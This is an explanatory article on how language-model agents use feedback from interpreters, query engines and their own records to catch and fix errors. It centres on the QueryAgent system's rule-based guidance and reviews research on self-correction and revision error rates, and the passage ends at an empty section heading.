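# How language-model agents use feedback from their tools to recognise and correct errors

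## How an agent works in steps and what its tools report

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model work on a task in a loop. The model picks an action, such as running some code or querying a database. The program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model picks again. Coding assistants, web research tools and systems that answer questions from a company's records all use some version of this loop. Each result arrives before the model picks its next action, so the agent has a chance to catch a mistake while it is still working. For example, an interpreter may return an error, a query may return nothing, or an action may turn out to contradict an earlier one. How much of this feedback the model can use without help from the surrounding program is an open research question.

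### The loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual form of the loop. At each step the model writes a *thought*, which is free text for planning or for interpreting what has happened so far, and then an *action*, which is a call to a tool. The tool returns text called the *observation*. A thought adds to the context, the text the model reads before it chooses again, but changes nothing outside the model. The context also holds every earlier action and observation, so the model reads all its earlier mistakes before making its next choice. The full record of a run is its *trajectory*.

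An agent can receive an observation and still fail to use it well. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia articles. In 23% of them, a search returned nothing or nothing useful, and the model had trouble recovering. Another 47% were reasoning errors, including cases where the agent kept repeating the same thought and action. The model was PaLM-540B, which is old by now, and the shares have surely changed since.

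### One question, step by step

Much of the early work on correcting agents from tool feedback used databases, where a reply is usually easy to check. A *knowledge base* stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, for example (Florida Panthers, sport, ice hockey). Its *schema* is the list of entity types, relations and properties that it allows. To get facts out, one writes a query. SPARQL, the standard language for triples, takes a triple with a blank in it and returns whatever fills the blank. SQL works on tables, and names the columns to return and the conditions a row must meet. Cypher, which came out of the graph database Neo4j, spells out a path, with entities in round brackets and relations as arrows. With invented names, the same question looks like this in each:

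```
SPARQL   SELECT ?arena WHERE { :Florida_Panthers :arena ?arena }
SQL      SELECT arena FROM teams WHERE name = 'Florida Panthers'
Cypher   MATCH (:Team {name: 'Florida Panthers'})-[:PLAYS_AT]->(a) RETURN a.name
```

An SQL engine rejects a query that names a nonexistent column, whereas a SPARQL engine normally accepts a query that names a nonexistent relation and returns an empty result.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *QueryAgent*, print the log of an agent answering "where do florida panthers play" from the knowledge base Freebase. Their system, whose rules match each error to its own guidance, has the model build the query piece by piece. The function `get_relation` lists the relations an entity has, `add_fact` adds one triple to the query, and the program runs the unfinished query after each addition. The run took eight steps. Four of them carry the story (relation names shortened,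 thoughts paraphrased):

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Venue" should lead to the place | `add_fact(Panthers, venue, ?place)` | Two entities with no name |
| 4 | Look at what ?place is | `get_relation(?place)` | from, to, team, venue |
| 5 | "Venue" should give the name | `add_fact(?place, venue, Panthers)` | Empty result; choose another relation |
| 7 | Try "arena_stadium" instead | `add_fact(Panthers, arena_stadium, ?place)` | BB&T Center, Miami Arena |

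The nameless entities in step 2 each represent a team's stay at an arena, which Freebase stores as a separate entity linked to the team, the venue and the dates. In step 5, the agent therefore searched for a stay whose venue is the Florida Panthers. Nothing matched because the Panthers are a hockey team.

### Three sources of feedback

*Environmental feedback* is information about a step that comes from outside the model. Renze and Guven (2024) make the same distinction between external and internal feedback in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*. *Intrinsic self-correction* is when a model revises its answer without any outside information. Huang and colleagues use three external sources of feedback.

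The interpreter, in this case Python, runs the action as code, so it catches errors in how the action is written. If the model leaves out an argument, as in `add_fact(?x, ?y)`, the returned message ends with "should have 3 parameters. You have 2 parameters."

The query engine runs the query against the data and can return an error of its own. Often, though, the only sign of a problem is a suspicious result, and the message then begins "Got empty result after adding this triple pattern". An empty result is weaker evidence of a mistake than a crash is, because sometimes the correct answer is that no such thing exists.

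The *reasoning memory* is the program's record of the steps taken, the variables created and the results obtained. If the model tries to return the variable `?boat` when no step has created it, the program can check the record and report "?boat is not a created variable", with a list of the variables that do exist. The record also helps interpret other signals. An empty result suggests that the model chose poorly among real options if the agent had already looked up the entity's relations, or that it guessed a relation name if the agent had not.

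QueryAgent's developers wrote these messages in advance as *corrective guidance*, expanding on what the tool itself produced. Python's own text for a missing argument may be as terse as "not enough values to unpack", and passing that on unchanged would give the model a *raw error message*.

Some mistakes, called *silent errors*, trigger no signal. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a traditional program throws an exception where it fails, but an agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong output. For example, the Panthers also have a relation called "location" in Freebase. If the model had chosen that one, the query would presumably have run and returned a city, and no tool would have reported an error.

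### Why early mistakes cost so much

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the steps are independent, and nothing corrects a mistake. The chance of finishing with no error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of finishing with no error drops below some level s. With step accuracy p, the answer is roughly ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance, that gives about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 at 99%, so raising step accuracy by four percentage points allows a task about five times as long.

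The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to be correct, whatever happened in earlier steps, and that any single error makes the task fail. Neither assumption holds for real agents, and some of the resulting errors make the estimate too high while others make it too low.

Take independence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) has a neat example with two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a quarter. But if both steps hang on the same coin toss and both need heads, the run succeeds half the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never does. Agents seem closer to the case where both need heads. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on jobs involving simulated web services, one at a time and then in dependent chains of up to 20. The model gpt-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single jobs, which predicts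 about 35% on the longest chains. It passed 72.7%. (The chains came from only eleven simulated worlds, so the 90% interval is wide, 45.5% to 90.9%, but even its lower end is above the prediction.)

Part of that gap comes from the grading, which covers only the last job and the earlier results that later jobs depend on, so an agent can make a mistake in the middle of a run and still pass. Successful runs on the longest unproblematic chains also made a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per job, so "20 steps" overstates what the agent had to get right. Wan and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from correlation, because a model that copes with the early jobs in a world tends to cope with the later ones.

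Errors can also build up faster than they would if each step were independent, because earlier errors can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total, adding one word's number per turn. All but the smallest models were near perfect on the first turn. Sinha and colleagues then edited the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the lower the accuracy at turn 100, and bigger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect even when the entire history was wrong.

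That result is encouraging for current models, but the experiment scores each turn only on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. A thinking model can therefore make a hundred correct additions and still end with the wrong total because of an earlier mistake. In an agent's run, a similar error might be a misread page or a bad line in a partly written query, and the earlier it occurs, the more later work depends on it.

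Some evidence suggests that faults enter early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the faults in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language models share a task. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was two thirds of the run. Humans have not yet checked how consistent the model's tracing was, but the step it chose was within one step of an independent human label in 59% of those runs.

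The assumption that nothing gets repaired matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that uses made-up rates. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of clearing the error, about six in ten survive.

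Repair has a cost too, since a check will sometimes flag a step that was fine. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) puts this into a formula. Let c be the chance that a check flags a real error and r the chance that the flagged error gets fixed. Let f be the chance that the check flags a correct step, and b the chance that the needless correction breaks it. Step reliability then changes from p to

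$$p' = p(1 - fb) + (1 - p)cr$$

and checking helps only when (1 − p)cr is larger than pfb. Correct steps far outnumber wrong ones, so false alarms weigh heavily. As an illustration, take p = 0.95, c = 0.8, r = 0.75 and b = 0.5. If the check flags 2% of correct steps, the share of clean 20-step runs rises from 36% to 55%. If it flags 10% of them, the share falls to 25%, and the agent would do better with no checking at all. The formula still treats steps as independent, so the direction is worth more than the exact figures.

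### Detecting, locating, naming, repairing

Self-correction involves at least four tasks: noticing that something has failed, finding the step where the problem began (the *origin step*), identifying the type of error, and fixing it. An agent can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the next, though papers on self-correction often treat it as a single ability.

In step 5 of the Panthers run, for example, the program correctly detected the failure from the empty result, and the error originated in that same step. But the program misdiagnosed the error. It advised the model to pick another relation, although, judging by the names, the relation was right and the mistake was in the third slot, which contained the team instead of an unknown arena. The agent still recovered by switching to a different route.

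Larger samples show the same separation. Wang and colleagues found that an agent or a tool had flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 failed runs, but no response in any run fully removed the fault. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same loop came back in another form. This does not mean that agents never repair faults, because a fully repaired run would probably have succeeded and so would not be in a sample of failures.

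Longer trajectories reduce models' accuracy more at locating errors than at judging individual steps. On the longest quarter of the trajectories in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models lost between 4 and 13 points of accuracy when they judged single steps, but between 11 and 22 points when they had to find the first error. Naming the type of error is also difficult. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) uses a benchmark called TRAIL, which has 841 labelled errors in 148 recorded runs, and scores location, category and both together. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a purpose-built diagnostic tool raised the share of correctly named errors from about 20% to between 42% and 46%.

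An error is harder to repair the further it has spread. *ParaRecover* (2026) groups its test cases on this basis. In the easier group, the mistake is in the previous round. In the harder group, it has spread through several rounds or new errors have followed, so the agent has to recover from a context already full of wrong results.

### How researchers keep score

Database questions often have several correct answers, and *F1* is a score that gives partial credit. Precision is the share of returned answers that are correct, recall is the share of correct answers that the agent returned, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The F1 in the Panthers log is 1, so the reference answer must contain both arenas. If the agent had returned only the BB&T Center, precision would be 1, recall 0.5 and F1 about 0.67.

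*Execution accuracy* is the share of questions for which the agent's query returns the same result as a reference query. Huang and colleagues call essentially the same measure "denotation accuracy" in their SQL tests. The measure gives no partial credit, and a wrong query counts as correct if it happens to return the right result.

*Recovery rate* is the share of runs with an error that nevertheless end correctly. It can be calculated over all such runs or only over those flagged by the *detector*, the check that decides whether a step has failed. Suppose 40 out of 100 runs contain an error and the detector flags 25 of those 40. If only 10 of the 40 end correctly, all of them flagged, the recovery rate is 40% of the flagged runs or 25% of all runs with an error. Neither figure counts runs that would have ended correctly without a false alarm, so a change to the detector can raise the recovery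 rate while lowering overall success.

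## Correcting from the final answer alone

The simplest way to catch an agent's mistakes is to check only its final answer. *Final-answer correction* covers every method that reviews a finished answer, or picks one from several, without using feedback from the agent's tools. Researchers developed most of these methods on single questions without tools, so the evidence comes mainly from maths problems and multiple-choice tests.

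### Reviewing, voting and scoring

The most direct method is to have the model review its own work. In the usual three-step version, the model answers a question, critiques its answer, and then answers again with the critique in its context. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes the general scheme as a critic that produces feedback and a refiner that uses it. In a self-review, the same model is both the critic and the refiner.

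*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which this works. Christina invites 16 friends to a party, needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come, and pays $2 a bag. GPT-3.5 first took off the quarter twice and got $18. When prompted to find problems with its answer, it corrected the total to $24. In a second example, about the price of yogurt, the model's first calculation was right, but it reported a mistake when given the same prompt.

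A variant adds worked examples to the prompt, each with a wrong answer, an explanation of the fault and a corrected version. QueryAgent's developers compared their rules with review prompts with and without such examples. The examples show the model what a useful critique looks like, but can also make it too ready to find fault. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence v.s. Critique* that prompts and examples that get a model to fix more wrong answers tend to make it keep fewer right ones.

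In voting, also called *self-consistency*, the program samples several answers to the same question and returns the most common one, so no critique is needed. Suppose each sample is right 70% of the time, the samples are independent, and the wrong ones all agree with each other. The majority is then right 78% of the time with three samples and 90% with nine. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35% with three samples and 27% with nine. In practice, voting benefits because wrong answers differ from each other, but it is less reliable when samples from the same model share mistakes.

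A *verifier* is a separate model or program that scores each finished answer, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the choice among K candidates as

$$\hat{\tau} = \arg\max_{\tau \in \{\tau^{(1)}, \dots, \tau^{(K)}\}} v(\tau)$$

where v is the score. Unlike a vote, a verifier can rescue a right answer that only one sample reached. In the 40% example, at least one of nine samples is right 99% of the time, so a perfect verifier would turn 27% into 99%. Real ones are much less dependable. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, had a model judge the same four candidates in a different order, and that alone changed which one it selected.

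Voting and scoring take more computation for an agent than for a single question, because each extra candidate requires a complete run. Counting votes also requires answers short enough to match exactly, so it doesn't work for most reports and programs.

### The 2023 experiments

By 2023 several papers had reported large gains from self-review. Huang and colleagues traced some of them to *oracle labels*, meaning that the program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the review as soon as the answer was right. A real user has no key. They reran the method with the key and without it, on GSM8K (school maths problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), among others. Accuracy in per cent:

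| Model and test | First answer | Review with the key | Review without it, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The answer key protects every right answer from revision, and on a multiple-choice test it also gives the model another guess whenever the last one was wrong. Without the key, GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look somewhat relevant and a request to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. The size of the loss also depended on the wording of the review prompt, but no wording that Huang and colleagues tried improved accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with one prompt and to 58.0% with another.

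They also found two unfair comparisons in earlier work. The first overlooked the number of responses each method used. In a *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, a debate that used nine responses reached 83.0%, while a plain vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. The second involved a weak initial prompt. An earlier paper had raised scores on a writing task from 44.0 to 67.0 by reviewing drafts for missing words, but its initial prompt did not clearly say that all the words were required. With that instruction added, a single call scored 81.8, and the review then lowered the score to 75.1.

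Self-review could fail because the model doesn't find the error or because it can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by the model PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on its location. GPT-4, the best of five models, named the right step (or correctly said that there was none) in 52.9% of cases.

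For the repair test, Tyen and colleagues gave the program the true location of the faulty step. The program kept everything before that step, had PaLM 2 rewrite it up to eight times until the result was different, and let the model continue from there. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a randomly chosen step fixed between 5% and 22%, so some of the gain came from having another try. In a simulation, the location had to be right about 60 to 70% of the time for the method's gains to exceed its losses on most puzzles.

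Models correct their errors less reliably when they are told only that an answer is wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on four-option maths questions and told them only whether each answer was right or wrong. After a wrong answer, guessing among the other three options would succeed a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 33%, but Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B each corrected only 17%, about half the rate expected from guessing. Much of the benefit of the feedback came from models almost never changing a right answer once told it was correct.

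### When another round of revision helps

The effect of a revision on accuracy depends on two rates. The *error-correction rate*, ECR, is the share of wrong answers that the revision makes right. The *error-introduction rate*, EIR, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a is the accuracy beforehand, then a(1 − EIR) of all answers were right and stay right, while (1 − a)ECR were wrong and become right. The new accuracy is

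$$a' = a(1 - EIR) + (1 - a)ECR$$

Subtracting a leaves a change of (1 − a)ECR − a·EIR, which is positive only if

$$\frac{ECR}{EIR} > \frac{a}{1 - a}$$

This is the earlier formula for checking a single step, with ECR in place of cr and EIR in place of fb.

At a = 0.8, the ratio has to exceed 4. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are right and 200 wrong, so a revision that breaks 5% of the right ones loses 40 and must fix more than 20% of the wrong ones to improve accuracy. At a = 0.5, the correction rate only has to exceed the EIR. At a = 0.95, the ratio has to exceed 19, so, as Reitich points out, no correction rate can make up for an EIR above 1/19, or about 5%.

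The rates in the table, calculated from outcome counts in two papers, show how much the starting point matters. The counts for the two GSM8K rows come from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions* (Zhang, 2026), and those for the other two rows come from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and BBEH is a set of hard reasoning puzzles.

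| Model and test | a | ECR | EIR | ECR/EIR | Needed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE multiple choice | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.12 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH open-ended | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | about 19 | 4.2 | +1.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27% | 2.5% | 10.7 | 12.3 | −0.3 |

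The DeepSeek and Phi models have almost the same ratio, but one gains 86 answers and the other loses 4. About half of Phi's reasoning hit a length limit, so its rates may not be typical. In the Claude row, revision overturned about three quarters of the right answers, but accuracy still rose because there were so few right answers to lose. That looks more like guessing again than correcting, and the gain is too small to be statistically significant.

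The condition also explains why accuracy barely changed on Tao and colleagues' multiple-choice test, even though the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones and so could partly distinguish the two. Changing a right answer always loses a point, but changing a wrong one gains a point only if the new answer is correct. Because some wrong answers were changed to other wrong answers, models that started at 75% to 95% accuracy had to change wrong answers 3 to 18 times as often as right ones to break even.

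If the two rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches ECR/(ECR + EIR). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a formula for accuracy after any number of rounds. With an ECR of 30% and an EIR of 5%, a model that starts at 80% accuracy rises to 82%, then 83.3%, and never passes 85.7%. A model that starts above 85.7% gets worse. Real rates probably don't stay constant, since Tao and colleagues found almost no gain after the first revision whatever they tried.

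Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, measured the rates for seven models on GSM8K and two other reasoning tests. Review raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6, left o4-mini's unchanged, and lowered the rest, including GPT-5's. The models that didn't lose accuracy had an EIR below 0.5%. That figure makes sense for strong models on easy tests. A model that scores 95% and fixes one wrong answer in ten will lose accuracy if it breaks more than about one right answer in 190. But the DeepSeek row shows that 0.5% isn't a general limit.

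Liu and Meng's most useful result is that a prompt can change the EIR. When GPT-4o-mini was told to verify first, its EIR fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. (An EIR of 2% can cause a loss of at most two points per round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds.) The prompt prevented the loss but did little to fix wrong answers. They think fixing those probably takes training.

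### Reasoning models

Developers have since done much of that training. They now train *reasoning models* by reinforcement learning, in which the model works through a problem at length and is rewarded when the result is right. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), one group rewarded self-correction directly, while DeepSeek rewarded R1 for right answers and it learned to recheck its earlier work without a specific reward for doing so. A current model may therefore have reviewed its answer several times before anyone sees it.

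The 2023 finding that models always become less accurate when they review their answers without outside feedback no longer holds. Reasoning models can recover from errors in their own working, and a further review often helps when the answer is easy to check. However, the gains for strong models are small, and some of these models still change correct answers to wrong ones.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted an error partway through a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Success rates dropped by an average of 78% for models under 30 billion parameters and 42% for larger ones, but DeepSeek-R1 mostly recovered.

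*First Try Matters* (2025) seems to conflict with this result. Kang, Deng and colleagues took 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, found the first candidate answer in each solution, and tracked whether it later changed. More than 90% of the later reflections only confirmed the existing answer, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. But the count starts at the first candidate answer, so it misses any errors a model caught before then. The two results are compatible if most of the useful correction happens early.

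Stav and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for review after the answer. They gave five models a second pass at satisfiability problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large's score rose from 35% to 65%, DeepSeek V3.1's from 79% to 93% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and revision made a right answer wrong on at most 2.1% of the problems. Across the BBEH puzzles, gains were larger on tasks that other models had rated as easier to check (a correlation of 0.65).

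This is difficult to reconcile with Tao and colleagues' theoretical argument that a model with no outside information cannot become less uncertain about the answer. A satisfiability formula already contains everything needed to check a solution, and a second pass can help just by adding computation. But Stav and colleagues did not compare the second pass with a vote that used the same amount of computation, so Huang and colleagues' objection about fair comparisons still applies. A few lines of ordinary code would also check a satisfiability answer perfectly.

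Other results are mixed. Zhang tested 29 open models on three benchmarks, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark, most often on yes-or-no reading questions. Training a small classifier to decide when to revise sometimes helped. On the yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 81% to 72% when it revised every answer but rose to 86% when the classifier chose which answers to revise. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves* (2025) found that reasoning models gain little from added correction methods and take much longer with them.

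Two stronger models behaved differently in *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test on telescope alerts. The experimenters asked each model to review its answers on 35 alerts for which it had reported low confidence. Claude Opus 4.7 corrected many of its errors and kept all its right answers. GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning, corrected some errors but changed nearly one in five of its right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed no answers and gave itself higher scores. These figures are rough, with only 35 alerts per model, but they suggest that before adding a review step, developers should measure how often their own model corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones on their task.

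### Judging what no tool checks

Final-answer methods have two advantages. They need nothing from the environment, so they work when a tool returns no useful errors, or when there is no tool, as in writing a letter or a summary. They can also judge meaning. Huang and colleagues note that models are better at assessing style or spotting an inappropriate response than at finding errors in their own reasoning, and that self-review had already worked for such purposes. A reviewer given the Panthers database question might also catch the silent error of returning a city instead of an arena.

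*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models correct an error when it appears to come from a user or a tool, but miss the identical error in their own output. Having a second model review the answer avoids this problem if that model is good enough. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2's worked solutions to the weaker Mistral on 500 arithmetic problems, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. Llama's accuracy fell from 84% to 67% when it was given Mistral's solutions.

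Judging a finished answer still gives a model little information about what to change. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions that met a few explicit rules. Three of the eight also judged all the results, and the writers then explained each failure and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but when a second attempt failed, it broke the same rule as before 85% of the time. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The judges agreed only moderately with human graders, and the writers had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong. An agent whose answer is rejected after 20 steps has a harder task, because it also has to work out which step to change.

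## QueryAgent: rules that match each error to its own guidance

QueryAgent, the 2024 system that produced the Florida Panthers log, checks each step as soon as it has run, so the agent doesn't have to search a finished run for the step that went wrong. When the check finds an error, the program identifies its type and gives the model a short message for that type. It selects the message with hand-written rules, so the diagnosis doesn't use a second model. Huang and colleagues, who built the system at Nanjing University and Microsoft, call this part ERASER, from "environmental feedback self-correction".

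### Eight functions and one worked example

The model builds queries only by calling functions from a toolset named PyQL, and the program turns the calls into SPARQL. PyQL has six functions besides `get_relation` and `add_fact`, which appeared in the Panthers run. `add_filter` adds a comparison, such as a length greater than 10. `add_max` and `add_min` keep only the result with the largest or smallest value of some variable, and `add_count` counts results. `set_answer` chooses which variable the query returns, and `execute` runs the finished query and ends the run.

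The prompt has four parts: the task and its rules, a short description of each function, one worked example, and the new question. Every question in a dataset gets the same example, which takes nine steps to find the most recent cyclone in the same category as Tropical Storm Rachel. The new question comes with a list of its entities, which the program has already matched to their Freebase identifiers.

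A Freebase entity can have far more relations than fit comfortably in a prompt. If `get_relation` finds more than 40, the program ranks them by how close their names are in meaning to the question, keeps the top 40 and shuffles them. The choice of which 40 to keep matters because a corrective message can't help the model pick a relation that is missing from its prompt. On 500 randomly chosen questions, ranking the relations instead of keeping the first 40 in their default order raised F1 from 45.6 to 56.3 on GrailQA and from 33.5 to 61.2 on WebQSP, two of the test sets.

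### The loop, line by line

In simplified form, the published algorithm is:

```
memory = empty
prompt = instructions + question + entities
repeat at most T times:
    thought, action = model(prompt)
    kb_feedback, python_feedback = run(action)
    info = facts about this step
    memory = memory + info
    error = check(kb_feedback, python_feedback, memory)
    if error:
        observation = guidance for this type of error
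        memory = memory - info
    else:
        result = kb_feedback
        observation = result
    prompt = prompt + thought + action + observation
    if action is execute(): stop
return result
```

The memory includes the action, its arguments, any variables it created and what the query returned. The check then compares the feedback and the memory with a set of *triggers*, which are conditions such as "the action is not one of the eight functions". If a trigger matches, its guidance replaces the tool's result as the observation. The model reads it and chooses its next action as usual, so a correction needs no extra module or special call to the model. However, each correction uses one of the T steps, and the algorithm doesn't limit how often the same message can come back.

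The triggers are independent, so a developer can add a rule for a new kind of mistake without changing the others. The rule's guidance enters the prompt only when that mistake happens. By contrast, a review prompt with worked examples grows with every case it covers, and the model has to decide which example fits.

After an error, the program deletes the step from its memory but leaves the thought, the action and the guidance in the prompt. The deletion stops a failed step from counting as progress. If a failed `add_fact` was meant to create the variable `?x`, a later `set_answer(?x)` should not pass the check, because nothing in the query defines `?x`. But the failed step is still in the prompt, so the model may act as if `?x` exists.

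This seems to have happened when the agent had to find "all the streams available on live 365", an internet radio service (relation names shortened, thoughts omitted):

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `add_fact(live365, broadcast_on, ?stream)` | Empty result; try another of the listed relations |
| 3 | A sentence about needing "a different approach" | Invalid action; choose one of the eight functions |
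| 4 | `get_relation(?stream)` | `?stream` is not bound to anything; look up Live365 first |
| 5 | `get_relation(live365)` | A list of relations |
| 6 | `add_fact` with the relation "distributes" | A list of streams |

The model had introduced `?stream` in step 2, but that step failed and the program discarded the variable, so the lookup in step 4 broke a rule. The guidance in step 2 also ended with a suggestion to try another approach if a new relation didn't work, and in step 3 the model followed this suggestion by writing a sentence instead of a function call. Two of the run's three errors therefore followed from the first correction, though the run still ended with an F1 of 1.

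### Why one symptom needs several rules

To illustrate the diagnosis, Huang and colleagues use a question about Tom Kilburn, a British computer engineer. The agent starts by looking up Kilburn's relations. In its fourth step, it leaves out an argument, and Python raises an error. This error needs almost no diagnosis, since the guidance only has to give the number of arguments the function takes.

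In the sixth step, the agent adds a triple to the query and the result is empty. The query engine returns the same empty result whatever the cause, so the program checks its memory. The agent had already looked up the relations of the variable `?computer`, and the relation in the new triple was not among them. So the model probably used a wrong relation name, even though the right ones were in its context.

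If the agent calls `add_fact` before any lookup, QueryAgent returns "You should use get_relation() first" and suggests which entity to look up. If the relation was on the list and the result was still empty, the relation exists but the triple as a whole matches nothing. QueryAgent then identifies the triple as the likely problem: "You likely add a triple pattern that can not match any graph on KB."

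Both situations are common. On GrailQA, the program caught an empty result from `add_fact` 821 times after a lookup and 740 times without one. If every empty result had triggered the same message, advice to look up the relations would have been redundant about half the time.

The rules still produce guesses, and the guess in the Panthers run was wrong. Most of the messages allow for this by describing the error and suggesting what to check. For example, when a filter leaves no results, the message begins with a suggestion that the model reconsider whether it needs a comparison.

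### What the 33 rules caught

Huang and colleagues wrote 33 pieces of guidance for GrailQA. They sorted them by the feedback each one needs and counted how often it appeared (the shares are calculated from their counts):

| Feedback needed | Pieces of guidance | Triggers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning memory | 9 | 4,729 | 59% |
| Query engine and memory | 3 | 1,923 | 24% |
| Python interpreter | 15 | 862 | 11% |
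| Python interpreter and memory | 2 | 341 | 4% |
| Query engine | 4 | 204 | 3% |

Nearly half of the rules deal with Python errors, but they account for only a ninth of the triggers. The program's own record of the run was necessary for 87% of the triggers. A system that passed on only what the interpreter and the engine reported would have had far less information to use.

The ten most frequent rules account for 86% of all triggers:

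| What the model did | Triggers |
|---|---|
| Asked for the relations of an entity or variable that had not appeared before | 2,867 |
| Added a triple and got an empty result, after a lookup | 821 |
| Added a triple and got an empty result, with no lookup | 740 |
| Added a triple with two new variables, after a lookup | 635 |
| Added a triple with two new variables, with no lookup | 464 |
| Asked for relations and got an empty result | 362 |
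| Added a filter before any lookup | 335 |
| Called a function that does not exist | 314 |
| Used the operator in `add_filter` incorrectly | 242 |
| Gave `add_filter` an invalid first argument | 171 |

(The last two rows add up to 413, though the first table gives 341 for the category they belong to, so one of the counts must be off. It makes little difference to the shares.)

The errors in the first row make up over a third of the total. Earlier corrections may have caused some of them, as in step 4 of the Live365 run, where the model used a variable that the program had just deleted. The counts don't separate these from errors where the model made up an entity.

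The rule about two new variables catches a problem that no tool would report. A triple such as `(?exhibition, subject, ?subject)` is legal in SPARQL and matches every exhibition in the database that has a subject. QueryAgent rejects it because neither variable connects to anything in the question. This is a convention of the toolset, which builds each query outwards from a known entity. An expert writing SPARQL by hand could start with such a triple and connect it later, but for a model that adds one piece at a time, the convention probably prevents more problems than it causes.

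The other 23 rules account for about 1,100 triggers, an average of roughly 48 each. A developer building a similar system could start with rules for the ten most frequent errors and add the rest as other errors turn up.

A rule can also fix a mistake that it wasn't written for. One GrailQA question reads "is angular frequency be defined by 1.0 radians per second?", and the expected answer is the unit, "Radian per second". The agent first tried to add a filter before any lookup, and then put a relation name where the operator belonged. It corrected both errors with the help of guidance, but its sixth action was `set_answer("yes")`. The rule that the answer must be an existing variable blocked this, and the model switched to `?angular_frequency`, which held the right answer. The rule happened to correct the model's reading of the question, but it doesn't take the question's meaning into account,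 so it would also have blocked "yes" for a user who really wanted a yes or no.

### How much the guidance helped

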